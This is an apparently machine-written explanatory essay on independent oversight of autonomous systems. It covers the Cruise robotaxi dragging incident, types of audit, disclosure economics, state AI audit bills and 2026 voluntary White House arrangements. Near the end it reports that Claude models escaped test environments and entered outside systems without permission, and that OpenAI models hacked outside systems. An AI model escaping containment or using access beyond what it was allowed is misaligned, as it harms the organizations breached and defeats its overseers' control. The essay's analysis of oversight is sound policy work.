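# Independent oversight of autonomous systems when companies have little reason to accept it

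## What independent oversight of autonomous systems consists of

Independent oversight means that people a company does not control examine its products or conduct. Aviation, nuclear power and medicines have had it for decades, but it is newer and patchier for autonomous systems. These are machines or programs that act without a person approving each step, such as driverless cars and AI agents. The companies that build them hold most of the evidence about their safety, including logs, test results and video, and outsiders mostly learn what the companies give them. One company's disclosures about an October 2023 crash in San Francisco are unusually well documented because it later published its lawyers' account of what it had and had not told officials.

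### The Cruise crash

Cruise, a driverless-taxi company about 79 percent owned by General Motors (GM), was expanding. On August 10, 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC, 2023) approved its paid driverless rides in San Francisco at any time of day.

At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing at Fifth and Market Streets against a red light, and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Nissan driver fled. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. Its software had classed the crash as a side impact and directed the car to pull out of traffic, with the woman still underneath. The car dragged her about 20 feet and reached 7 miles per hour, according to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV, 2023), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars.

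Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to reconstruct the next day, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from the firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC. An engineer had posted about the dragging on an internal channel by 3:45 a.m. Staff discussed it at leadership meetings at 6:00 and 6:45, which 109 people attended in total. Before the company's call with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, the deputy general counsel considered the dragging the "biggest issue candidly," according to a colleague's notes.

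Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging on the call with NHTSA. The plan was to play a 45-second video from nine cameras, which included the dragging, and wait for questions. Staff told each other that the video "speaks for itself". But the presenter's home internet connection kept failing, and NHTSA's officials never saw the whole video clearly. An hour later the company met the DMV and, by its employees' account, had the same trouble. Then a Cruise manager telephoned the CPUC with talking points that left out the dragging. The manager remembered offering to play the video, but the CPUC's analyst swore that no such offer was made. The video first ran cleanly at 3:30 p.m., when Cruise showed it to the city's transport, police and fire officials. They noticed the car's second movement, had Cruise replay the recording as many as half a dozen times, and got straight answers.

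NHTSA requires a written description of what happened before, during and after a crash. Cruise's first-day and ten-day reports also omitted the dragging. The thirty-day report, which Cruise filed after consulting GM, included it.

Officials found the omission because they could get the recording. NHTSA had asked for the video, Cruise sent it on the afternoon of October 3, and the agency's staff saw the dragging in it. The DMV heard about the dragging from another agency and received the full footage on October 13. The DMV maintained that the footage Cruise played on October 3 had ended at the car's first stop. Quinn Emanuel thought it more likely that Cruise had played the whole video, or tried to, and a forensic check of the presenter's computer did not settle the question. The firm called this dispute "really beside the point", which seems right, because either way nobody at Cruise told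 the DMV that the car had dragged a woman down the street.

NHTSA opened an investigation on October 16, and on October 24 the DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect. The *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists among the grounds that the vehicles were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations in every city and recalled 950 driving systems.

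Fines took longer. Cruise offered the CPUC $75,000 in January 2024, and a CPUC judge asked why the company should not pay $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the fifteen days on which the commission lacked the full story. The commission approved the higher sum on June 20, as Chiem (2024) reported in *GM's Cruise To Pay Calif. $112K Fine Over Robotaxi Crash*. NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty on September 30, as Chapman (2024) reported for the Associated Press. It also required two years of extra reporting and quarterly meetings. In November, the U.S. Attorney's Office announced a criminal settlement in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The settlement included a $500,000 fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, which lets prosecutors revive the charge if the company breaks its promises.

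The penalties total about $2.1 million. SFist (2024), a local news site, reported that the injured woman received $8 million in a settlement and that the CPUC had rejected calls for an independent investigation. Losing the permits seems to have hurt Cruise more than either sum. It halted the company's driverless business in California, and by mid-December Cruise had announced that it would cut 24 percent of its staff.

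### Is it safe, what happened, who pays

The officials, lawyers and engineers in the story were answering different questions and needed different tools, so "accountability" is too broad a label for all of this.

An external audit would address whether the car was safe to put on the street. In such an audit, people outside a company examine its systems or practices against a stated standard and write a report. An auditor testing Cruise's software in the summer of 2023 could have checked what the car does after hitting a person who ends up low on the ground. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, analyzed the technical causes of the crash, but only in December, and a study of one accident is narrower than an audit of the system.

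Establishing what happened on October 2 falls under regulator access, a public authority's legal power to see records, enter premises, question staff or test a system. NHTSA's crash-reporting order and the CPUC's written demand for data are examples. The case also shows that such powers can fall short in practice. Officials who relied on Cruise's narration misunderstood what happened, unlike those who had the raw recording and watched it to the end.

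An independent remedy settles who pays for the woman's injuries. It lets an injured person obtain a decision and compensation from a body the company does not control. A private settlement is not fully independent, because the company has to agree to it, and its value to the injured person depends on being able to go to court if the offer is poor. The fines cannot replace an independent remedy because they do not compensate anyone.

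Success on one of these does not guarantee the others. A company can settle generously with a victim while no one outside the company learns how the machine failed, and a clean audit does not help a person who has been hit by a car.

### First, second and third parties

Auditors conventionally classify reviews by who carries them out, and Raji, Xu and colleagues set out this classification for AI in *Outsider Oversight* (2022). In a first-party audit, or self-assessment, a company examines its own product. In a second-party audit, a customer or other contractual partner examines the product or hires someone to do so, as when a city checks a facial-recognition system before buying it. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent body is engaged to examine the product, usually against standards fixed beforehand.

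An audit by an outside firm may be independent in name only. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, commissioned what would usually be called a third-party audit from the consultancy ORCAA. HireVue controlled the scope, which was limited to the documentation of a single assessment, and required people to sign a nondisclosure agreement before reading the results. ORCAA did not independently examine the data or the models. Raji and colleagues argue that when a company selects and pays the auditor, decides the scope and access, and faces few consequences afterwards, the audit may be "functionally indistinguishable" from self-assessment.

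Self-assessment is still useful. The company's own engineers know the system best and can look at everything in it. In *Assessing AI*, a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, Bogen (2025) credits internal reviews with helping firms find risks early and leaving records that outsiders can examine later. Self-assessment becomes a problem when somebody presents it as independent oversight.

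### The parts of independence

Calling a reviewer a "third party" does little to establish its independence, so it is better to examine its arrangements with the developer. Bogen grades independence partly by whether the developer controls which systems are reviewed, what questions the reviewer may ask and what becomes public. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that AI developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. It proposes mandatory disclosure of financial ties, terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between the industry and its auditors.

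Together, these works provide seven questions to ask of any overseer. The last column of the table applies them to Quinn Emanuel's review of Cruise.

| Question | Weak answer | Strong answer | Quinn Emanuel at Cruise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the overseer? | The company | A regulator or accrediting body | Cruise and GM |
| Who pays? | The company, directly | A public budget or common fund | Cruise and GM, as clients |
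| Who sets the standard? | The company | A law or an outside body | The clients set the questions, many of them taken from regulators' accusations |
| What may the overseer see? | What the company selects | Whatever the overseer asks for | All of Cruise's staff and documents, but no interviews with regulators |
| Who receives the report first? | The company | The authority or the public, no later than the company | The boards of Cruise and GM |
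| Who can cut it? | The company | Nobody, or only under fixed rules | The clients, who published it with a redacted engineering appendix |
| Who can act on it? | Only the company | A body that can stop the product | The boards, and then the CPUC, which ordered Cruise to file it |

An overseer can do well on some of these questions and badly on others, as Quinn Emanuel and NHTSA did. Cruise chose and paid Quinn Emanuel, but the firm had very good access, with more than 205,000 documents and 88 interviewees. It also criticized Cruise, blaming poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Cruise neither chose nor paid NHTSA, but on the morning of October 3 the agency's officials could see only what came through a bad connection.

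A hired reviewer's omissions can be as informative as its findings. Smith (2024), commenting for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, noted that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about those of GM, the other client. The firm also excluded the safety of the cars from its review. It concluded that the evidence so far did not establish that anyone at Cruise had meant to mislead regulators. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the agency's investigation.

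Anyone who had only the lawyers' report would have formed a milder view of the matter than the account Cruise eventually signed. That is not enough to call the report a whitewash, because companies settle charges for many reasons, the charge concerned one written record and not every meeting, and the U.S. Attorney's Office credited Cruise with a thorough internal investigation.

Deciding who controls the text is also difficult because some secrecy is legitimate. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. Buck, of the AI safety organization Redwood, uses the term "evidence-laundering" for reports whose conclusions rest on facts that the report leaves out. Buck does not mean this as criticism, and will probably choose another term because this one sounds so negative.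 The practice lets an assessor use commercial secrets without revealing them. But readers who cannot check the evidence have to trust the assessor, so who chose and paid the assessor matters more when a report discloses less.

### Following the rules and having good ones

The row about standards does not show a problem that is particularly serious in AI, where companies have largely written their own standards. A safety framework is a developer's own set of rules for finding and limiting severe risks from its models, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) counts twelve companies that had published one by May 2025, and distinguishes two kinds of review that an outsider might do. A compliance review checks whether the company follows its framework, while an adequacy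 review assesses whether the framework, and the way the company applies it, is good enough for the risk.

In the Cruise case, checking whether the car followed the company's design rules gives a very different result from checking whether those rules were safe. Cruise staff explained the car's second movement by saying that remote operators had characterized the crash as a minor collision, for which the "design response" was to pull over. Their draft talking points said, "We have not identified a fault in AV response." That claim is almost defensible if one applies Cruise's own design rules and accepts the mistaken reading of the crash. But the rule itself is indefensible, because it lets a car drive off before establishing that no one is under it.

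Compliance is easier to check because the reviewer can compare what the company does with its written framework, without first settling how dangerous the technology is. Homewood and colleagues expect these reviews to help because people tend to perform better when they know an audit is coming, and because a board may learn of lapses that managers missed or employees kept to themselves. But the company writes the framework, so it could pass every year by making only lax or vague commitments.

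Compliance reviews also vary widely, though companies would use the same name for all of them in a press release. At the minimal end of the range that Homewood and colleagues describe, a big accounting firm examines structural material such as public documents and organization charts, and the company announces that a review took place but does not wait for the result before releasing anything. At the other end, accountants and technical experts examine procedures, staff and systems every year. The company publishes a summary and holds back certain actions until it has fixed failures in key areas.

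Judging adequacy means taking a position on what could go wrong and how much risk is tolerable. Buck points out that an assessor who asks whether a developer is on track to handle later dangers, as well as present ones, must rely on contested assumptions about the future. That makes the verdict easier to attack, but the question is still unavoidable. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as both verifying what a developer claims about safety and security and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards, which somebody still has to write.

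### Five views

People who agree that companies should not be the only judges of their own machines disagree about what oversight to put in place. Some favor voluntary oversight, in which developers invite outsiders in on agreed terms. Others want private inspectors licensed by the state. A third group thinks only a public regulator with the power to approve, inspect and stop systems is enough. Supporters of liability and compulsory insurance would make companies and their insurers pay for harm and let them work out how to prevent it. Others want independent investigators to study accidents and learn from them, as in aviation. These approaches are often combined. Their supporters disagree about whether anyone can trust an inspector whom the company chooses and pays, how much outsiders must see, and what would make a company accept oversight when it has little to gain from it.

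## Why companies decline outside scrutiny

A well-known argument in economics, that companies will open themselves to scrutiny without anyone forcing them, mostly doesn't hold for AI developers and driverless-car companies. If it did, there would be little need for most of the oversight that people propose. The reasons it fails explain a lot of how these companies behave.

### Why silence should not last

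*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) examines what sellers will tell buyers when only the sellers know how good the product is. In its example, a monopolist sells boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller may label a box vaguely or leave it blank, but may not lie. Buyers assume the worst that the label allows. They take "at least six" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven apples would have written seven and charged more, and they presume a blank box is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the exact number. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) similarly finds that buyers expect anything a salesman withholds to be unfavorable to the product.

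When companies can choose whether to publish their safety results, the safest one publishes to stand apart from the others. Customers then think less of the companies that are still silent, because the best one is no longer among them, and that gives the next safest a reason to publish too. This continues until only the worst company is silent, and customers can infer that it is the worst. Economists call this process unraveling. If it worked, a government would only need to punish companies for lying about their results.

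Some people who study AI companies already, in effect, count silence against them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored developers only on what they had made public, so a company could raise its score by publishing more.

Grossman acknowledged that the argument assumes statements are very easy to make and check, and that buyers know the seller knows the truth. Apples are easy to count, but a doctor who wanted to explain a contribution to the study of ulcers might first have to give the patient four years of medical school. An AI developer faces the same difficulty when explaining why its model is unlikely to help somebody build a weapon.

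### When disclosure costs money

*Truthful Disclosure of Information* (Jovanovic, 1982) is one of the papers that introduced a cost of disclosure. Even a modest cost stops the unraveling early. Suppose companies' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, customers will pay one unit more for each point, and proving a score costs *c*. Customers can't see a silent company's score, so they assume it is the average for silent companies.

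If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and every company below some cutoff *t* is silent, the average score of the silent companies is *t*/2, and customers assume each of them has that score. A company exactly at the cutoff does equally well either way. It gets *t* − *c* if it discloses, where *c* is the cost of disclosure, and *t*/2 if it doesn't, so *t* = 2*c*. When disclosure costs 10, only companies above 20 disclose and a fifth stay silent. A company with a score of 19 stays silent even though customers assume its score is 10, because it would have to spend 10 to gain 9.

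This calculation is still optimistic because it assumes that customers value the whole safety benefit, when much of the danger from autonomous systems falls on other people. The Cruise car in San Francisco, for example, dragged a pedestrian. If customers value only a quarter of the benefit because the rest goes to strangers, the company at the cutoff gets *t*/4 − *c* by disclosing and *t*/8 by staying silent. These are equal when *t* = 8*c*. At the same cost of 10, the cutoff rises to 80 and four fifths of companies stay silent.

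In general the cutoff is 2*c* divided by the share of the benefit that customers value, up to a maximum of 100. The table gives the percentage of companies that stay silent.

| Cost of disclosing | Customers value all of the benefit | Half | A quarter | A fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 8% | 16% | 20% |
| 5 | 10% | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| 10 | 20% | 40% | 80% | 100% |

Companies have more reason to accept outside scrutiny when audits cost less or when they must bear the losses they cause others, though the second incentive is weaker for a firm that could not pay for the harm it caused. Some developers also have few customers to pressure them. Brundage and colleagues point out that Safe Superintelligence, for example, does not prioritize releasing products, so buyers have little influence over it.

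Grossman proposed warranties as a fallback for products whose quality is hard to describe. A carmaker that can't prove its cars are well built can still promise to pay when one breaks down, and buyers will be suspicious of a carmaker that promises less than full cover. But a warranty is a contract with the buyer, so it doesn't protect pedestrians.

Opponents of audit laws could reasonably cite Jovanovic, who found that markets produce *more* disclosure than is good for society and offered no support for making it compulsory. But Jovanovic also warned that the results seemed to depend on special features of the model, particularly the assumption that nobody can misrepresent anything. That assumption is hard to defend for an industry in which Cruise admitted filing a false report. The article is also about the quality of goods people buy, whereas the strongest case for overseeing autonomous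 systems concerns people who did not buy them.

### When nobody knows what the company knows

Managers may also withhold information even when releasing it would not hurt the firm's earnings. Dye (1985) asked why in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*. One answer is that outsiders can't tell whether there is anything to release. A company can't easily prove that it has no test results, so a company with bad results can pass for one that never ran the test.

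With the same scores, suppose disclosure is free but half of all companies have never measured their safety. Customers would value an untested company at 50, the average for all companies. The silent group now contains the untested companies and any tested companies that scored below the cutoff for disclosing. The cutoff, *t*, must equal this group's average, so *t* = (50 + *t*²/200) / (1 + *t*/100), which gives *t* ≈ 41. A company that tested itself and scored 5 can stay silent, and customers will treat it as if it had scored about 41.

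A company that expects a bad result has an incentive not to run the test, because then there is no result to hide or leak. Outsiders may not know what to ask for, just as officials did not on the morning after the Cruise crash.

Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, combine the two explanations. In their model, each company has its own cost of disclosure, which outsiders can't see, and having no information counts as an infinite cost. A company discloses when the value of its news, minus that cost, is at least the value the market gives a company that stays silent. They tested the idea on earnings forecasts and found that managers volunteer a good deal of bad news, which a single fixed cost would rule out. If costs do vary this much, silence is weak evidence about any particular company, because it could reflect bad results or cautious lawyers.

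The paper also corrects the common claim that any cost of disclosure prevents full disclosure. When very bad outcomes are common enough, a company loses so much by being taken for a bad one that every company pays to disclose. But this penalty works only through the price customers pay, so it would do little to make AI companies disclose the risk of a catastrophe, which would mostly harm people who don't set that price.

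Safety information also goes out of date. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) models companies that hold observations of different ages, and finds that those with recent observations pay to certify them while those with older ones stay silent. Brundage and colleagues think an accurate audit of an AI system could become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes the system. A developer that wants to remain credible therefore has to keep paying for new audits.

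### Which objections are legitimate

"Cost" has so far meant anything from an auditor's invoice to a ruined lawsuit. Some of these costs are good reasons to limit what outsiders see, while others are good reasons only from the company's point of view.

Companies may decline outside scrutiny because a written finding that a system is dangerous could help anyone it later injures sue them. Bertomeu and colleagues count litigation among the costs of disclosure, though they note that staying silent can also get a company sued. The fear is rational but hard to defend publicly, because an injured person should be able to find out that the company knew of the danger. A better argument, which has some merit, is that engineers and reviewers write less candidly when a jury may one day read their doubts. However, courts have not settled what reasonable care means for advanced AI, and Brundage and colleagues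 expect a credible audit to help a company show that it took care. An audit is therefore a legal risk mainly for companies that expect bad findings or don't plan to fix them.

Developers have real trade secrets, such as how they train a model, but the economist's idea of sensitive information is much broader. Dye counts as proprietary anything whose release could change the firm's future earnings. That includes a training method, but also a test showing that a robotaxi doesn't notice people lying on the road. The public has some interest in protecting the training method but none in protecting the test result. Even for the training method, the need for secrecy is a much stronger objection to publication than to inspection. As Brundage and colleagues note, companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, possible buyers and the security firms they hire to break into their systems.

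The risk of model theft is probably the best reason companies have to decline outside scrutiny, because more access can create the danger that oversight is supposed to reduce. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its maker's permission. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* accepts that security concerns may keep companies from describing how they guard their weights or watch for disloyal staff. It adds that a company may lack the authority to publish what it has shared with a government or another company. Brundage and colleagues compare the problem to arms control, where the facts that would reassure the other side are often the ones a country most needs to hide. Still, an auditor can learn a great deal from staff interviews and records of safety decisions without access to the weights.

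Outside review can delay a release, and developers are racing each other. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or approve a release early. They also worry that if only some companies accept audits, the careful ones will pay for them while the others make the same safety claims for less. This is a fair complaint from a single company but a weak argument against a rule that applies to everyone, since such a rule removes the disadvantage among the companies it covers. Those companies would still face competition from places the rule doesn't reach. China produces many advanced models and, according to Brundage and colleagues, has less independent assessment.

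A company may reasonably ask what standards an auditor will judge it against. Brundage and colleagues, who want audits, concede that existing regulations contain few substantive safety standards and generally require only that companies have some policy. They also expect some auditors to refuse the riskiest systems because they fear the developer will sue over an unwelcome report. Legislators in many states have heard the objection about missing standards, and it has had more success with them than any other.

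### What happened to the audit bills

The audit requirement in SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the most powerful AI models, went through several versions. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed amendments that would have started audits in 2028. The bill's final text moved the date up to January 1, 2026, and required developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, noted that the auditor would have to certify a report listing any instances of noncompliance.

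In a July 2024 letter asking for changes, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, objected to the state enforcing safety rules before any harm had occurred. The company said its leaders had spent months on its safety framework, and applying it to a first product launch still "uncovered many ambiguities". It argued that in such a new field, a state agency could easily be wrong about what prevents catastrophes. This is a good argument against officials dictating methods but a weaker one against audits, because an outside reader is likely to catch ambiguities in a company's rules.

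In August, the legislature dropped a planned new regulator from the bill and let the existing Government Operations Agency write binding rules for auditors. The sponsors' *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explained that the rules would protect the integrity and independence of audits, and that the attorney general could seek penalties against auditors who knowingly misrepresented important facts. Anthropic (2024) then wrote that the bill could meaningfully improve the prevention of serious risks, but it still listed auditing among its concerns. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) connects that concern to the agency's new power over private auditors. The provision meant to make audits trustworthy therefore still worried a company that had come to accept most of the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the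 bill in September.

California tried again in 2025 with SB 53. Legislators added third-party assessments on the advice of a state working group, then removed them. A later analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists the removal of independent audits, which would not have begun until 2030, among several cuts made "to address opposition concerns".

New York's legislature passed an audit requirement in its AI safety law, the RAISE Act. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), the requirement was dropped during months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* also reports that neither California nor New York kept the audit requirement.

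Illinois kept its requirement for a yearly outside check on whether large developers follow their own safety frameworks. Three trade groups, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress, called the requirement premature, saying there were no certified auditors, settled methods or accepted standards. Dougherty (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, told legislators private auditors would make "highly subjective determinations".

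The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights found this objection weak, and the center seems mostly right. The audits don't begin until 2028, and the auditor compares a company's conduct with what the company itself has written. If that comparison is subjective, the most likely cause is vague drafting, which the companies can fix themselves. The center quotes one framework in which the company promises only that "we may also solicit external expert input", which nobody could audit.

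The AI auditing profession barely exists, as the trade groups say, but waiting for it to develop is unlikely to work, because few people will train as auditors or write standards for audits that no one has to buy. Legislators can also require audits and build the profession at the same time. A California bill, AB 1405, would make AI auditors enroll with the state and follow generally accepted industry standards, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

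Companies can discourage outside scrutiny through their terms of service. A researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent has to ask it, which looks just like misuse. Brundage and colleagues report that terms written to stop misuse also make honest researchers fear losing their accounts or facing legal action. They treat this effect as inadvertent, which is plausible. A developer could largely correct it within a week by publishing what testing it allows and promising not to retaliate against people who report flaws. Doing so would reveal no secrets and delay no release, so companies have less excuse for leaving this problem alone than for resisting scrutiny in other ways.

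### Why some companies asked for audits

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers, do not fit this pattern. Both supported the Illinois bill while the trade groups fought it, and Anthropic sent representatives to the signing in July 2026. In September, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists independent assessment and mandatory evaluations before a model's release among them. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) described OpenAI as the most supportive company in Senate talks on a bill. Days later, OpenAI endorsed the audit requirement in the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* called this the company's first support for a federal audit mandate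 and noted that the endorsement covered only parts of the bill.

The worked example does not explain these endorsements, because no company in it gains from a compulsory audit. Companies above the cutoff disclose their scores anyway, and those below it would have to pay to disclose scores that were not worth disclosing. A developer that asks for the rule must want something that the example leaves out.

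A company may support an outside audit because it is worried about its own technology. People at these companies say that their technology could do great damage, and some of them surely mean it. Anthropic's record is at least consistent. In 2024 it praised the parts of SB 1047 that made companies write safety plans and tied those plans to liability, but it resisted letting the state decide what worked. The Illinois audit holds a company to rules it wrote itself, so Anthropic's views changed less between the two bills than its move from complaint to endorsement suggests. However, a company that merely expected to pass the audit would support it too.

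Public trust is another possible motive, but a developer can't earn it alone. If it hires its own auditor, skeptics can point out that it paid for the audit, as they did with HireVue. A legal requirement makes the result easier to believe. Brundage and colleagues expect credible audits to help developers sell to governments and cautious businesses.

The Illinois law covers only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it doesn't fit well with the suspicion, often held by critics of regulation, that large companies want rules that crush small competitors. The law could still help OpenAI and Anthropic by burdening large rivals that have spent less on safety. But that burden is roughly what the law is for, so the companies' possible self-interest is a weak argument against it.

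The desire for one national rule is the explanation with the most direct support, because OpenAI has stated it. Its representative told Illinois senators in April that the federal government was best placed to lead, but that Illinois, California and New York could together create "a de facto national direction of travel". MultiState reports that OpenAI calls this approach "reverse federalism". Legislators estimate that the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market. A company facing dozens of different state laws might well accept an audit in exchange for a single standard, particularly if Congress overrode the state laws. But OpenAI backed the Illinois bill without that override, so the desire for one rule can't be the whole explanation.

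OpenAI's wish for uniform rules probably explains the timing better than the other motives do, though sincere concern may also have played a part. The company has given up little so far, because the Illinois audit covers compliance but not adequacy. Its request for evaluations before release goes well beyond that audit and deserves to be taken seriously. The request will start to constrain OpenAI when a bill specifies who runs the evaluation and who can stop the release.

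## The case for voluntary oversight

Voluntary oversight is current federal policy in the United States. President Donald Trump opposes new AI legislation, and after meeting the heads of six companies in September 2026 he praised their "tremendous self-policing", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Self-policing has worked well in nuclear power but poorly in chemicals, and AI developers currently look more like the chemical companies.

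### What its supporters argue

Trump thinks outsiders would struggle with AI models. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," he told reporters. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes the same point more carefully. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Forum in 2023, shortly after a first round of White House pledges, as Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* recounts. The Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* argues that a developer's own teams know its systems deeply, so outside assessment can complement their work but not replace it. Developers would bring in assessors at the times and depths "most likely to produce meaningful test signals". The Forum also points to a shortage of qualified assessors and technical standards, as did the trade groups that fought the Illinois bill.

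The Forum says outsiders can help by checking a developer's tests, running different ones, or supplying knowledge the developer lacks, for instance about biological weapons. It also reports that rerunning a developer's tests often reveals subtle but important problems, such as mistakes in how staff ran them or results that change when someone slightly rewords a prompt. That finding is hard to reconcile with letting the developer decide whether anyone reruns the tests.

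A company that knows its system well may also fail to act on what it knows. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the September meeting, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, OpenAI's staff understood the danger and their managers overruled them. An auditor who understood the models no better than the staff did could still have read the warnings and taken them to the board, and that might have been enough.

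Speed is a better argument for pledges. The six companies signed theirs on September 29, 2026, and later agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 93 days after signing. The compulsory audits in Illinois don't begin until 2028. When the Biden administration announced the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* in July 2023, it also promised to pursue bipartisan legislation, but three years later Congress was at an impasse and a different president was collecting a second set of pledges.

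Supporters also say that fixed rules become outdated. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the recommendations of an earlier House task force on AI. Thresholds based on computing power illustrate the problem. SB 1047 and a pending federal bill apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵. De Mooy (2026) explains in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that regulators like such numbers because a developer knows them before training starts. But developers can plan a training run to stay just below the line, more efficient algorithms need less computing power for the same result, and a small amount of later training can add abilities that the number doesn't reflect.

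This is a good reason for any statute that sets technical thresholds to include a way to change them, and De Mooy proposes letting an authority update the criteria. The same point is a weak argument against requiring audits, because a duty to let an outsider check whether a company keeps its own safety rules doesn't go out of date when the models improve.

### What the companies have agreed to

One of two federal arrangements is Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, and which invites developers to show the government their models early. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework and a set of classified tests. The tests measure only cyber capabilities, so unusual helpfulness with biological weapons would not qualify a model for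 review. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. This period comes before a limited early release, which may be well ahead of the public one, though people often describe it as 30 days before release. A draft in May allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm. The signed order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or clearance.

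The White House has kept the framework secret. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups, from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, wrote to Trump asking for its release. They accepted that parts might have to stay confidential. But they objected that nobody outside knew the standards or how the process was structured, and that sharing these only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers.

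De Mooy doubts that the arrangement is voluntary in practice. During the eight weeks officials spent designing it, an export-control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 through a restricted two-week rollout. About 100 organizations had early access to models under unpublished criteria. De Mooy suspects that developers cooperated because they expected to be worse off if they resisted. The government has no statutory power to demand the models, but it evidently has other ways to put pressure on developers.

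The second arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, followed a run of embarrassing incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got out of test environments and entered other organizations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord on September 29. It asks each company for four layers of checks:

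1. Controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use.
2. An internal team that verifies those controls and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone else.

The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met Trump's AI task force. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that by December 31 each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls, with minimum standards for those controls due by January 31, 2027. The wording is softer for the board committee, which companies "will aim to" have meet by the same date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets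 deadline for external auditor*.

| | Executive order | Accord, with the December dates |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for refusing | None in the order, though officials have used export controls | None announced; Trump calls the accord "morally binding" |
| Who examines the model | Government agencies, with classified tests | An auditor the company hires, with no announced qualifications |
| When the work must end | Access lasts up to 30 days, but the order doesn't say what happens next | No date for finishing an audit |
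| What the public learns | The framework is secret, and the order requires no public findings | No announced duty to publish |

A company could hire an auditor on December 31, receive a report in 2029, file it away and still have kept its December promise. It could also hire someone unqualified, and whether companies should choose their own auditors at all is a separate dispute. But the accord is only two months old, and its signatories agreed to keep meeting to work out standards. It also mentions that laws might eventually make sense. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord a start. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, seemed more satisfied and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

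### How nuclear operators police each other

People who argue that an industry can police itself usually cite the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). After the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a presidential commission recommended strict rules from the regulator and told the industry that it must also "set and police its own standards of excellence". The utilities founded INPO that December. In 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling gave a good description of how INPO works while considering whether oil companies should copy it.

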